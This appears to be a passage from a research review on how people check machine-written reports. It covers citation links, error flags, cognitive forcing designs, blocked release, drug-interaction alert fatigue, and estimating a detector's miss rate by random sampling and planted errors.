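Small differences of this kind are easy to miss. In *NewsBench* (2026), fact-checkers reviewed over 200 claims that experts had marked true but a model judge had flagged as false. In 60% of these cases, the flag was right or the claim was ambiguous in a way that mattered. One claim was that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile program had expired, when some remained. In an example from *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026), a machine-written report dated the end of a British investigation into Amazon to February 2024, but the government page it cited gave 3 November. A reader who checked only that the page covered the right case and that the case had closed would have missed the error.

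The reader also has to judge the source itself. The test report may describe the trial accurately, but Brightwater sells the pump, so an independent test would be better evidence.

Finally, the reader decides what to change. A careful correction would be "In a two-week trial that Brightwater ran at one station in May 2023, the M2 cut energy use by 33%." The reader also has to delete the forecast and any recommendation that depends on it. In other cases, only the citation needs correcting. *Deep FinResearch Bench* also describes a report that gave the right price for Synopsys's acquisition of Ansys but cited a page that had never existed, so deleting the claim would have removed a true statement.

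### Why an accurate quotation can reassure

A hurried reader might click the link, see "cut energy use by 33%" highlighted in yellow, and return to the draft. That reader would have confirmed the quotation but learned nothing about utilities' bills.

Suppose 100 sentences each draw a conclusion from a quotation, and 10 of them are wrong. Two misquote the source, and the other eight quote it accurately but draw too strong a conclusion, which is a common error in machine-written summaries. A reader who checks the quotations against the source will catch only the two misquotations. Eight of the remaining 98 sentences are still wrong, so the chance of error has fallen from 10% to about 8%, but a reader who treats a matching quotation as a complete check will act as if it were zero.

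The position of the link adds to the problem. The link is attached to the quotation, which is the part of the sentence most likely to be right, and the conclusion after "so" has no link.

Software may be able to help readers compare a claim with its source. *ScientistCrew* (2026) describes a system that writes and checks scientific papers. To test the system's auditor, the developers planted claims that went beyond their evidence, such as a result on one dataset extended to two. They left the numbers unchanged, so checking the figures alone would not have exposed the errors. In three runs, the auditor flagged every planted overstatement and raised two false alarms. But the developers both built the auditor and chose the errors, so it may do worse on errors that arise naturally.

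### Claims that no single link can settle

Some claims rest on several documents. Checking that "Brightwater earns more per employee than any of its rivals" requires the revenue and staff numbers of every rival. The claim could be false even if every link leads to accurate figures, for example because one company counts contractors as employees and another does not. The judge's instructions in *CompareDR* allow it to combine evidence from several sources but not to infer missing premises. Here the missing premise is that the companies count employees in the same way.

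Other claims have no link because their support appears earlier in the report. *DEER* (2025), a benchmark for machine-written expert reports, traces these claims back to citations in previous sentences or sections. It treats those citations only as possible evidence, since a conclusion may go beyond the sentences it builds on.

A claim about the absence of something is harder still. If the draft states that no regulator is investigating Brightwater, a link to one regulator's website can't prove it. Suppose the reader thinks there is a 20% chance of an investigation, and that a search of public records would find it 75% of the time. If the search finds nothing, the chance that an investigation exists is

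(0.2 × 0.25) / (0.2 × 0.25 + 0.8) = 0.059

or about 6%. A more thorough search would lower this figure but not to zero. "A search of three regulators' public records on 4 May found no investigation" is a claim that another reader can check.

Even specialists have trouble judging claims in long research reports. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) had PhD-level specialists check machine-written reports on questions from their own fields. They hid 143 claims with known answers among the others and warned the specialists about hidden tests. The specialists judged only 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly. Because 120 of these claims contained planted errors, someone who rejected everything would have scored 84%. The specialists therefore caught between 53% and 73% of the planted errors, depending on how many of the 23 sound claims they judged correctly.

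The specialists then reviewed verdicts and evidence from AI agents that had searched the literature. Over three rounds, with a better agent each time, their accuracy rose to 90.9%. When only the agent was right, they adopted its verdict about 80% of the time, and when only they were right, they kept their own about 83% of the time. When both were wrong, they never corrected the error. Some of the improvement may have come from their reviewing the same claims again.

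### How data analysts check a machine-made analysis

In *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?*, Gu, Shang and colleagues (2024) provide early evidence on the order in which people check things. They watched 22 professionals at a software company review analyses by a version of ChatGPT that writes and runs code. Participants could read the model's explanation and code, and could search and sort the original data, the intermediate tables and the result. They made 52 checks, 39 of which involved an analysis with an error.

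In 41 of the 52 checks, participants began by reading the explanation or code to learn what the model had done. Many turned to the data only when something looked wrong. Participants noticed a possible problem on 31 occasions, and on 17 of these they examined the data next.

Participants also used sanity checks. One wanted to see whether a set of percentages added up to 100, another thought 2,800 flights in a day seemed too many, and a third noticed *Jurassic World* in a list of Bollywood films. Such checks take seconds and require no knowledge of code, but they work only if the error produces an odd result.

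Following the model's procedure can create false confidence. One task was to find how many items customers had bought in November and then returned. The model counted the total quantity returned instead of the number of different products. One participant looked through the original data but used the model's explanation and code to work out what the answer should be. The participant therefore repeated the model's mistake, got the same result and accepted it. An analyst who reads a model's reasoning before opening the source could make the same mistake.

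Gu and colleagues did not measure which approach found more errors, and their tutorial had already shown participants a faulty analysis. The specialists in the *DeepFact* study reached their own verdicts before seeing the agents', which may have protected them from this kind of false confidence. Another later experiment measured how well people detected errors with three kinds of supporting material.

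### The full text, selected passages or an explanation

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) gave 162 people 15 answers that a language model had extracted from three articles about threatened animals. The answers included each study's location, its main finding and its recommendations. On average, 30% were wrong. The researchers had prompted the model to make these errors plausible, for example by giving "Alberta, Canada" as the location of a study in Scotland.

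One group could open the full article, and another could open the three paragraphs whose words best matched the answer and its topic. A third saw only a model's explanation of the answer. The researchers excluded articles for which a participant had not opened enough of the material, so the results describe people who did look at it.

| Measure | Full article | Three paragraphs | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
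| Time per correct judgement | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |
| Judged correctly | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Accepted the answer | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Caught wrong answers | about 74% | about 81% | about 40% |
| Rejected right answers | about 9% | about 16% | about 2% |

The last two rows are estimates from the published averages. If 30% of the answers were wrong, the share of wrong answers caught is

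0.5 + (share judged correctly − share accepted) / 0.6

The group with explanations caught significantly fewer errors than either of the others, but it also accepted nearly all the correct answers, so the three groups did not differ significantly in overall accuracy. At the same rates, in a report with 10 wrong claims and 190 correct ones, readers with the full article would catch about 7 errors and reject about 17 correct claims. Readers with the three paragraphs would catch about 8 errors and reject about 30 correct claims, and readers with explanations would catch about 4 and reject about 4.

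The test was unfavorable to the explanations because the researchers had instructed the model to justify every answer, even the wrong ones, although it sometimes explained why an answer was wrong instead. Participants believed a different AI was checking the answers. In the *DeepFact* study, by contrast, the agents looked for evidence themselves and the specialists could dispute their verdicts. Together, these results suggest that a second model can help a reader who has formed a view and can examine the evidence, but can mislead one who sees only its explanation.

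For short answers such as a location, accuracy was similar in all three groups. For lists and summaries, people with the full article were more accurate than those with explanations. They were also more accurate than people with three paragraphs, though that difference could be due to chance. Selected passages may be enough to check a date or a place, but checking a conclusion may require more of the document. None of the wrong answers was a subtle overstatement like the Brightwater forecast, and readers would probably catch fewer errors of that kind.

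### When a correction takes extra effort

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment with 2,784 people as evidence that people are less likely to correct an AI's errors when correcting them takes extra effort. The experiment, reported in *Bias in the Loop* by Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), gave each participant ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Above each table was a figure for one year and category of emissions. The researchers chose these figures but presented them as "according to the AI". Half the participants only had to mark each figure as right or wrong. The other half also had to type the right value if they marked a figure wrong. The analysis covered the last seven tables, four of which had a wrong figure.

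Having to type corrections led people to accept more errors but reject fewer correct figures. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%, but that gain disappeared when the researchers controlled for participants' characteristics. Looking for the right value may have led some people to realise that the AI's figure was correct. The increase in accepted errors matters more when the purpose of the check is to find them.

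The table was always on the screen, so the experiment also shows how often people find an error when they don't have to open the source.

| Error in the AI's figure | Share caught |
|---|---|
| A slip such as two confused digits | 82% |
| A real figure from the wrong year or category | 77% |
| A figure that broke the rules for what to count | 31% |

The rules appeared at the bottom of every screen, yet people missed more than two thirds of the errors that required them to apply the rules. These errors most resemble an overstated conclusion, because the figure may be in the source and still not support the claim. A link can take readers to the right table, but they still have to understand what the figure means. The participants were online workers, and an emissions specialist would probably do better.

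### The costs and benefits of checking

A simple explanation for this behaviour is that people check when they expect the benefit to outweigh the effort. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, a separate project from the study of highlighted code. It comprised five studies with 731 people. Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, and a simulated AI suggested an exit. The AI's accuracy was usually about 80%.

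When the AI gave only an answer, people accepted more wrong suggestions in harder mazes. Highlighting the AI's proposed path made no clear difference in small and medium mazes, but it led people to accept fewer wrong suggestions in the largest, where following a coloured line was much easier than solving the maze. Written directions such as "left, up, right" did not help. The 15 people shown a line that turned blue after crossing a wall accepted none of the wrong suggestions. In another of the studies, people accepted fewer wrong suggestions when each correct answer paid 50 cents than when it paid one cent.

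People could compare the highlighted path directly with the maze, so in that respect it is more like a link to an exact passage than like a typical justification.

For a reader of a report, the account can take the same form as the earlier rule for when a claim is worth checking. The reader checks if

p·q·B > c

where p is the reader's own estimate of the chance that the claim is wrong, q is the chance that a check would find the error, B is what the reader personally gains by finding it, and c is the effort. B may be far smaller than the organisation's loss from a missed error. If a check takes 5 minutes and finds half of all errors, a reader who thinks 5% of claims are wrong will check only if finding an error is worth at least 5/(0.05 × 0.5) = 200 minutes of effort.

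If readers must also correct an error they find, with effort k, the condition becomes pq(B − k) > c. This fits the fall in corrections that Beck and colleagues observed. It also fits their finding that people with more favourable attitudes to AI missed more errors, since those people presumably estimated p to be lower.

Bonuses had no clear effect in that experiment, which seems to contradict the maze results. But only the most accurate 10% of participants would receive the £0.75 bonus, so on average it was worth less than a penny per table, close to the one-cent payment in the maze study. Beck and colleagues suggest instead that people were already trying as hard as they could.

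Another of their results fits less well. Half the participants first saw three wrong figures and half saw three right ones, but the two groups performed about the same afterwards. Those who saw the errors should have raised their estimate of p and checked more carefully, unless they had not noticed them.

People say they weigh the effort of checking against its benefits. In the chatbot survey by Warren and colleagues, 38.9% of users said that high-stakes subjects prompted them to double-check. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 51% of participants reported checking selectively, depending partly on the stakes, and 38% said they always checked, though click records make the 38% figure hard to believe.

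### Predictions for flags, links and deadlines

A flag should increase checking of the marked claim and reduce checking of the rest. In the 200-claim report, 30% of flagged claims and 1.2% of unflagged ones are wrong. A reader who knew these rates would check a flagged claim if finding an error were worth at least 33 minutes of effort, but would check an unflagged one only if it were worth at least about 14 hours. This roughly matches the behavior of the car buyers who asked more follow-up questions about red numbers and the plant operators who rarely checked green lights.

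The medical experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues fits this account less easily. The red bar showing high uncertainty about an answer should have increased clicks, but it had no significant effect. Perhaps people thought they would not understand the medical sources, which would mean a low q. But the account is weak because it can explain almost any result after the fact by assuming a suitable change in beliefs. A better test would ask readers to estimate p and q before they decided whether to check.

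Links to exact passages reduce c, so they should increase checking, especially in long documents. But a link can also reduce p. Ding and colleagues found that citations raised trust even when they were random, and they treat trust as a willingness to stop monitoring. If a link halves the reader's estimate of p, cutting the effort of a check from 60 seconds to 20 still makes checking 1.5 times as attractive as before, but cutting it only to 40 seconds makes checking less attractive.

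The evidence that links to specific passages make checking faster is stronger than the evidence that they lead to more checking. In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, selected paragraphs cut the time per judgement by 28%, apparently without reducing the number of errors caught. Participants were required to open the material, however, so the experiment did not test whether the paragraphs would lead readers to check more often. The creative professionals who were given coloured, clickable quotations did not open significantly more sources.

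Time pressure makes each minute more valuable, so it should reduce checking and favour quick checks over thorough ones, but the evidence is mixed. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias in pathology, cites a 2008 study in which people relied on automation more under time limits and a 2022 study in which they relied on it less. The value of time could explain both results if consulting the automation also took time in the 2022 study.

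Quick checks may be sensible under a deadline, but they favour the errors that are easiest to find. Suppose an analyst has 50 minutes for the 200-claim report, and two of its 10 errors are inaccurate quotations. Matching a quotation for every claim, at 10 seconds each, would take 33 minutes and find those two errors but none of the overstated conclusions. The analyst could instead spend 5 minutes on each of 10 claims, reading the source closely enough to find 60% of errors of any kind. This would find an average of 0.3 errors if the analyst chose the claims at random, but 1.8 if they came from the flagged claims, and those could include overstated conclusions.

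## When an alert appears and whether readers can ignore it

An analyst with 50 minutes to check a report can skip a flag as easily as a source link. An organisation can respond by changing when flags appear, or by holding the report back until someone has dealt with them. Either change takes time, and a hurried reader can still respond to the flags without comparing any claim with its source.

### Four arrangements for one report

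In the report with 200 claims, the detector flags 27, including 8 of the 10 wrong ones. Suppose reading the report takes an hour and checking one claim takes five minutes.

| Arrangement | What the reader must do | What the software logs | How it becomes a formality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks visible from the start | Nothing | Sources opened, edits | The reader ignores the marks, or reads only the marked text |
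| Marks revealed after a first reading | Read the report unaided and note any doubts | First doubts, later changes | The reader scrolls to the end and notes one doubt |
| Release blocked until the reader deals with each flag | Open the source or give a reason, 27 times | Sources opened, reasons, times | The reader opens and closes each source, or pastes in the same reason |
| Compulsory checks of random unflagged claims | Check 20 of the 173 | Claims drawn, verdicts, evidence | The reader marks all 20 as supported |

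Visible marks require no extra work. An unaided first reading takes an hour, though a conscientious analyst would have spent that hour anyway. Dealing properly with every flag takes 135 minutes, and the 20 random checks take 100 minutes. A reader who opens each flagged source for ten seconds can get past the block in under five minutes, with all 27 sources logged as opened.

Blocking also applies only to flagged claims, so it doesn't help readers find the two errors that the detector missed. An unaided reading or a random check could catch those errors.

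### Answering before seeing the advice

Asking readers to first read the report without marks is a form of cognitive forcing, which means designing a task so that people must stop and think before they can accept a suggestion. Checklists and diagnostic "time-outs" served this purpose in aviation and medicine before researchers tried cognitive forcing with AI.

Later studies usually start from an experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), reported in *To Trust or to Think*. They analysed the answers of 199 people who looked at pictures of meals and chose a replacement for the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation at once. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds or click a button before they saw them.

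| When the AI was wrong | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identified the right ingredient | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice | 64% | 48% | – |

The three forcing designs reduced overreliance, but when the AI was wrong, people using them still did much worse than people who had no AI. The designs did not differ significantly from each other, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer making people answer first over simply making them wait.

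Over all the questions, forcing made no difference to accuracy (57% compared with 56%). The averages imply that when the AI was right, people identified the ingredient about 67% of the time with forcing and 72% without. If 95% of an AI's suggestions were right, people who behaved like this would be slightly less accurate with forcing (about 65% compared with 69%) but would catch more than three times as many of its errors.

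In this experiment, participants rated forcing designs as significantly more complex, but their trust in the AI and their wish to use the system did not fall significantly. Later papers nonetheless often describe these designs as unpopular. Participants who trusted the AI more tended to do worse when it was wrong, so user satisfaction would have been a poor basis for choosing a design.

Delayed advice may also arrive after the decision. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), participants read short medical cases and decided whether patients needed a blood transfusion or neurosurgery. In 31 of the 102 decisions where the software's recommendation was wrong, they answered and moved on before it appeared. In the rest, 29 participants kept a correct answer they had already chosen, and only two switched to a wrong one. Having their own answer seems to have protected them from bad advice,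 but another 26 had already chosen a wrong answer. Analysts who have mentally approved a report may also resist a flag that appears afterward, even if it is right.

### Forcing designs with language models

Language models make the task harder to control, because people can mix the model's text with their own. In *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation*, Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues (2024) asked 34 employees of a large company to answer eight questions about its personnel policies. Each question came with a policy document and a model's suggested answer, and half the suggestions had no support in the document. Each participant used one of three aids on half the questions: writing an answer before seeing the model's, reading the document first, or seeing highlights on the passages most similar to the suggestion.

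Unsupported suggestions lowered the quality of the final answers from 5.77 to 4.34 on a checklist of six questions, and none of the aids significantly reduced that loss. With 34 people, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit. Participants also used only 13% of the unsupported suggestions, compared with 92% of the sound ones, so the aids had little overreliance left to prevent.

Writing an answer first did not always protect people from the model's errors. One participant began by telling the customer that the information was not available, then saw the model's unsupported answer and submitted a version of it. Others kept a correct answer and added the model's wrong one. The resulting text told a customer to use a corporate credit card for a private hotel booking, and in the next sentence to use a personal card. An analyst who adds a correction but leaves the false claim in place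 would produce the same kind of contradiction.

The extra work may also have led people to use the model's text more often later. People in the write-first group used it on 61% of the questions where they did not have to write first. The highlighting group used it on 42% of the questions without highlights, though the difference was not statistically significant. Ashktorab and colleagues suspect that people were making up for the earlier effort, and recommend requiring the extra work only when the model is not confident. That would save work but would not cover errors the model makes confidently, which flags also tend to miss.

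A question can force people to think without making them write an answer. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review five writing plans and the drafts a model had produced from them. Three of the plans contained a planted fault, such as a missing step. Before giving a final verdict, one group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan, and another had to say what would happen if the most important step failed. A third group answered both questions, and a control group just clicked "Proceed".

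People who looked for assumptions accepted significantly fewer faulty plans than those who imagined a failure, but they did not do significantly better than the control group, who clicked "Proceed". After adjusting for differences between participants, Ghosh and colleagues found that the odds of accurate feedback were less than half as high in the assumptions group as in the control group, which reverses the unadjusted ranking. They still recommend the assumptions question, but the experiment does not show that it is better than no question.

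The questions did not measurably increase mental workload, perhaps partly because they had no right or wrong answers, so participants could continue whichever answer they chose. Participants found the question about failure more helpful, although the group that answered it had the lowest unadjusted accuracy.

In the logic and bean-counting experiment by Bo and colleagues, every participant answered alone before seeing the model's advice. The simplest intervention, a fixed sentence reminding people to verify the advice, did best. On the logic questions, it raised the share of bad advice people resisted from 44% to 56% and the share of good advice they followed from 66% to 71%. Another intervention gave the reasoning but withheld the final answer, leaving people to work it out. They then resisted 63% of the bad advice but followed only 58% of the good. On the bean-counting questions, that intervention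 nearly doubled the time people spent on the advice relative to their first attempt. People rated the advice as less helpful with every intervention than without one.

The reminder improved the balance between justified and unjustified reliance for the logic questions only, and each person answered just two of those. Bo and colleagues warn that a fixed message may lose its effect with long use. Everyone gave a first answer, so their experiment also cannot measure how much doing so helped.

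*Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (Chen and Gero, 2026) gives the clearest evidence on the drawbacks of slowing users down. Chen and Gero tested six chatbot designs that did this on 24 people doing short writing tasks. One design had users draft their own reply before the model answered, and another made them hold down four keys at once to see the text. All six increased workload and time compared with an ordinary chatbot. They also made people feel that the writing was more their own, but the study did not test whether anyone found errors.

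Participants adapted their work to each constraint and sometimes put their effort into satisfying it instead of doing the task. The researchers had met this problem while building one design, which required prompts of at least 20 words. Users could easily reach that minimum by repeating the same words, so the researchers added a check for repetition. Chen and Gero also cite research by Zhi and colleagues in which starting a task without a model improved critical thinking when people had enough time, which an analyst facing a deadline may not have.

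### Blocking release

Software can enforce a check more firmly by refusing to release the report. *Human Oversight-by-Design for Accessible Generative IUIs* (Jerry, Moreno and Martínez, 2026) describes such a system for medication instructions that a model writes for patients. If automatic checks find that the text contradicts the prescription data or lacks a safety warning, a human reviews it before release. The log records which signal triggered the review, which passages the software flagged and the reviewer's reasons. Supervisors look for repeated overrides of the same kind, which may mean a threshold is wrong. Jerry and colleagues have not reported a test with users.

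For an analytic report, the designer must decide what the reader has to do to unlock the release. Opening the source is easy to log, but the log doesn't show whether anyone read the source. A written reason takes more thought, though the reader can invent one without opening the source. Many writing tools let people accept every suggestion at once, so an experiment on written reasons must also separate their effect from the effect of deciding on each item individually. *Think Before You Accept* (2026) uses a suitable design, in which 130 students accepted or rejected each of eight AI writing suggestions and half also had to justify every decision.

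A stricter rule would require readers to enter information found only in the source. For the claim that demand for Brightwater's pumps grew by 12%, the reader would have to select the sentence in the annual report that supports or contradicts it, or record that there is none. This would make it harder to click through without reading, but a reader could still select the sentence about 12% revenue growth and move on, even though the claim is about demand.

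Any block also needs an emergency bypass, like the exception in ICD 206 for urgent reports. The software could release the report with a list of unresolved flags. If the bypass takes one click and nobody reviews its use, people will probably use it routinely.

### What happened with prescribing alerts

Hospital prescribing software has the longest record of warnings that interrupt people at work. When a doctor orders two drugs that may interact, the software displays an alert, and the doctor must change the order or override the warning. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025), a review of 44 studies, estimates that clinicians override 79.8% of these alerts. Rates in individual studies ranged from 55.4% to 95.7%.

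A high override rate does not necessarily mean that doctors are careless. The share of overrides that reviewers judged inappropriate ranged from 3.2% in one study to over 90% in another. Pharmaceutical Press cites an emergency department where only 28 of 382 alerts (7.3%) were clinically appropriate. Staff overrode more than 90% of the 382 alerts, and the researchers judged most of the responses appropriate. A doctor who overrode every alert there would have been right about 93% of the time but would have missed all 28 clinically appropriate alerts.

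The reasons doctors record for overriding an alert reveal little about whether they followed its advice. Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023), in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, examined 7,098 alerts from one Saudi hospital in 2020. Doctors overrode 92.2% of them. The most common reason was "Will Monitor as Recommended" (33%), followed by a promise to adjust the dose as recommended (27.1%). Doctors who gave these reasons may have done what they promised, and so followed the advice, or they may have just picked the first convenient option. The log looks the same in both cases. O'Sullivan and colleagues also found that reasons such as "Will monitor" gave little insight into alert fatigue.

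Some alerts appear at the wrong time, and users are right to override them. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes one that told doctors to verify a patient's home medications when they opened the record before the pharmacist had finished the first part of the job. A drafting tool would have a similar problem if it required sources for a paragraph that the analyst was still writing.

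Hospitals have tried to make alerts rarer and more relevant. According to O'Sullivan and colleagues, common methods include restricting alerts to the more severe interactions and using laboratory results or other facts about the patient to decide when to show one. The effects of these methods are harder to establish, because studies measure alert fatigue inconsistently and only five of the 44 studies assessed clinical outcomes. *The Impact of Customized Screening Intervals* (2024), for example, studied a Belgian hospital that adjusted how far apart two prescriptions could be and still trigger an alert. Its outcome was the daily number of alerts per 100 prescriptions. That is a good measure of the burden on staff, but a fall in alerts would not by itself show that the software still caught the dangerous combinations.

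The overall benefit is uncertain too. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* cites reductions of up to 81% in hospital medication errors with decision-support software, but warns that clinicians can get into the habit of overriding alerts and so miss genuine ones. *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes* describes the effect of interaction alerts on patients as unproven.

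### How far this applies to reports

The 80% override rate for prescribing alerts does not predict how often analysts will dismiss flags. A doctor may have seen the same warning about the same two drugs hundreds of times and can often dismiss it safely from memory. A flag on a report usually concerns a new sentence, and an analyst who has not opened the source has much less basis for dismissing it. Analysts also write fewer reports than doctors write prescriptions. However, a prescribing alert usually identifies the danger, while many flags include no reason.

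The problem with stock reasons probably carries over, because it requires only a busy person and a field that accepts any answer. Overrides would probably be hard to interpret too. In the 200-claim report, an analyst who correctly dismissed all 19 false alarms would have an override rate of 70%. A manager who treated that as negligence would encourage the analyst to change correct claims.

Tiering is also worth copying, though its benefits in hospitals are poorly documented. Suppose 5 of the 27 flags concern claims that could lead someone to board a ship or sell a large holding. If only those 5 blocked release, checking them properly would take 25 minutes instead of the 135 needed for all 27, and the other 22 could remain as passive marks. The tiers should depend on both the harm an error could do and the detector's score.

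### Sampling the unflagged claims

An organisation cannot tell how many errors a detector misses by checking only the flagged claims. If it checked all 27, it would find 8 errors whether the other 173 claims contained 2 or 20. To estimate the miss rate (1 minus the sensitivity), it also has to check some unflagged claims. A computer should choose these at random, because readers would pick claims that look odd or are easy to check.

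One report is too small for this. If a reader checks 20 of the 173 unflagged claims, two of which are wrong, the chance that the sample includes at least one error is

1 − (153 × 152) / (173 × 172) = 0.22

If 20 checks of unflagged text found no errors, the error rate in that text could still be as high as about 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Spending 100 minutes on random checks would also be an inefficient way to improve this one report, since they would find 0.23 errors on average.

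The results become useful when an organisation combines many reports. If U is the number of unflagged claims, r is the share of sampled claims that are wrong, and F is the number of errors among the flagged claims, then

miss rate = U·r / (F + U·r)

Suppose 50 similar reports contain 8,650 unflagged claims and 400 flagged errors, and readers find 12 errors in a random sample of 1,000 unflagged claims. That suggests about 104 missed errors (8,650 × 0.012) and a miss rate of 104/504, or 21%. With only 12 errors in the sample, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 12% to 31%.

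The formula assumes that readers recognise every error in the claims they check. Suppose they find 90% of the errors in flagged claims but hurry through the random sample and find only half. They would report 360 flagged errors and about 6 in the sample, giving an apparent miss rate of 13%, when the true rate in this example is 20%. Checking the sample less carefully therefore makes the detector look better than it is. A second person can guard against this by rechecking part of the sample without seeing the first reader's verdicts.

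### Planting known errors

An organisation can also put errors into drafts deliberately and count how many get through. Because it knows where the errors are, it doesn't have to rely on readers to count them. Suppose someone alters 100 correct claims across several drafts and the detector flags 70 of them. Its miss rate for these errors is 30%. If readers find 12 of the 30 it missed, the other 18 have got past both the detector and the readers.

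Planted errors can also help correct the error count from a random sample for errors that readers miss. If readers recognise 60% of the planted errors they check, and find 7 natural errors in a sample of 1,000 claims, the sample probably contained about 12 natural errors (7/0.6).

Planted errors may be easier to catch than natural ones, as Goo and colleagues found with bad citations, so an organisation should copy mistakes from its own past reports, including dropped caveats and overstated conclusions. Readers who know they are being tested may also check more carefully than usual, which would understate the miss rate.

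A planted error must never reach a commander or an investor. The safest approach is to plant errors in copies of old reports. If an organisation uses live drafts instead, the software should keep the original sentences and restore them before release, whether or not the reader finds the errors.

### A protocol for accountants

*Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (Huang, Xiao and Wang, November 2026) proposes a procedure that combines several of these steps for judgements such as whether a company can stay in business. The accountant records an estimate, the evidence for it and a confidence level before seeing the model's output. (This is a different team from the one that tested specialists with *DeepFact*.)

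The software's output must link each claim to a location in the source documents. A separate panel lists missing information, unresolved assumptions and anything that would change the recommendation. The protocol does not allow the software to present a confidence figure as calibrated unless someone has tested it on separate cases with known answers. Token probabilities and the model's self-reported confidence do not count as calibrated, so the proposed workflow expresses uncertainty in words.

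The accountant then rates how much they agree with the model, notes any evidence that they or the model left out, and explains where their reasoning differs from the model's. The final record contains the first estimate, the model's output, these answers and a signed conclusion.

The team tested software that checks parts of this record, and it gave the intended result on all 26 invented sequences of steps and all 33 invented records. The software can check whether the required entries exist and refer to each other correctly, but not whether an explanation is good. In a later version with stricter rules, a record passed even though its text described one accounting figure and its source link pointed to another.

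A search of real bank reports revealed a similar problem with links. The team searched for a £36 million allowance for losses on one category of Barclays's mortgages. In the top result, £36 million was the total of a different table, and the entry for that category was £7 million. A link to that page would have led a hurried reader to a matching number that referred to something else, so the protocol requires links to specify the table, row and column.

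Nobody has yet tested whether accountants make better judgements with the protocol. Huang, Xiao and Wang warn that compulsory checks can become "ceremonial", and that recording an estimate first may make people cling to a mistake. They propose an experiment comparing unaided judgement, plain advice, advice with the verification questions, and advice with the questions and a further exchange with the model. All participants would record an estimate first, so the experiment could not show whether that step helps.

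## Results from intelligence and financial analysts

Most of the experiments on flags, hedges and links used paid online participants. Analysts might check sources better or worse than these participants do. They know their subject, which should help them spot errors, and publishing a false claim could damage their reputation. But they also work to deadlines, and those who use a drafting tool every day may have learned that it is usually right.

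### Expertise, incentives and realistic tasks

Studies of AI advice disagree about how common automation bias is. In *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, Ziadeh and Knoche (2025) suggest that the choice of participants explains much of the disagreement. They reviewed studies of systems that give reasons or evidence for their recommendations, for example about a patient's diagnosis.

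| Participants and task | Studies | Automation bias |
|---|---|---|
| Online workers, tasks in which they had no stake | 5 | Found in all 5 |
| People with expertise, tasks unlike their work | 2 | Found in both |
| People with expertise, realistic tasks | 7 | Weaker evidence in 3, none in 4 |

The survey reports nine studies that found automation bias, although its groups add up to ten. Its explanation is mainly motivational: online workers earn more by finishing quickly, so they have little reason to examine a recommendation. The two studies in the middle row support this, because their participants had relevant knowledge but still showed the bias when the task was unrelated to their jobs. Two studies are limited evidence, though, and the experts in this row included medical students.

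The pattern could also have other causes. Four of the five studies with online workers asked for predictions, such as whether a criminal would reoffend, and people may rely more on AI when a question is hard to settle. Experts are also hard to recruit, so studies of them may be small, and a small study can easily miss a real bias. The survey counts studies, so a small study that found nothing gets the same weight as a large one.

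Even experts may rely too much on what software has marked. Ziadeh and Knoche warn that searching text or images is tiring and that people doing it may end up looking only at what the AI has highlighted. They cite two studies of experts in support. The survey recommends telling users what a system is likely to miss, which a flag on a single sentence cannot do.

A direct comparison of military and civilian participants is consistent with the survey. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all of whom had attended university and were 25 or younger. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy, using the shape of its wings and tail. They then saw advice from an AI or a human analyst,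 which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer.

In the easier rounds, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the public. These are percentages of all trials, including those in which the advice was right. When Kahn and colleagues counted only trials with wrong advice and adjusted for differences such as age, sex and performance in practice rounds, the rates were about 8% for the cadets and about 18% for the public.

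The cadets' resistance would be less useful if they also rejected good advice. Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected good advice in about 45% of trials, but this figure is probably misleading. They write that they counted only trials in which the AI disagreed with the participant's first answer. But each person had five easier rounds, and four of the nine experimental conditions involved AI advice, so the 702 members of the public should have had about 1,560 AI trials in total (702 × 5 × 4/9). The analysis includes 1,592. For the cadets, the expected total is about 524, and the analysis includes 516. The analysis therefore seems to include nearly all the AI trials, so a participant who was right from the start and stayed right would count as having rejected the AI's correct advice.

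It is also unclear why the cadets did better. Their training may have helped, as Kahn and colleagues suggest. But the cadets were also much better at the task, scoring 77% in practice compared with 52% for the public, which is hardly better than guessing. The statistical adjustment may not have fully removed the effect of that gap. The public took part in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become common. In their survey answers, the public tended to agree that AI is more accurate than people, while the cadets tended to disagree.

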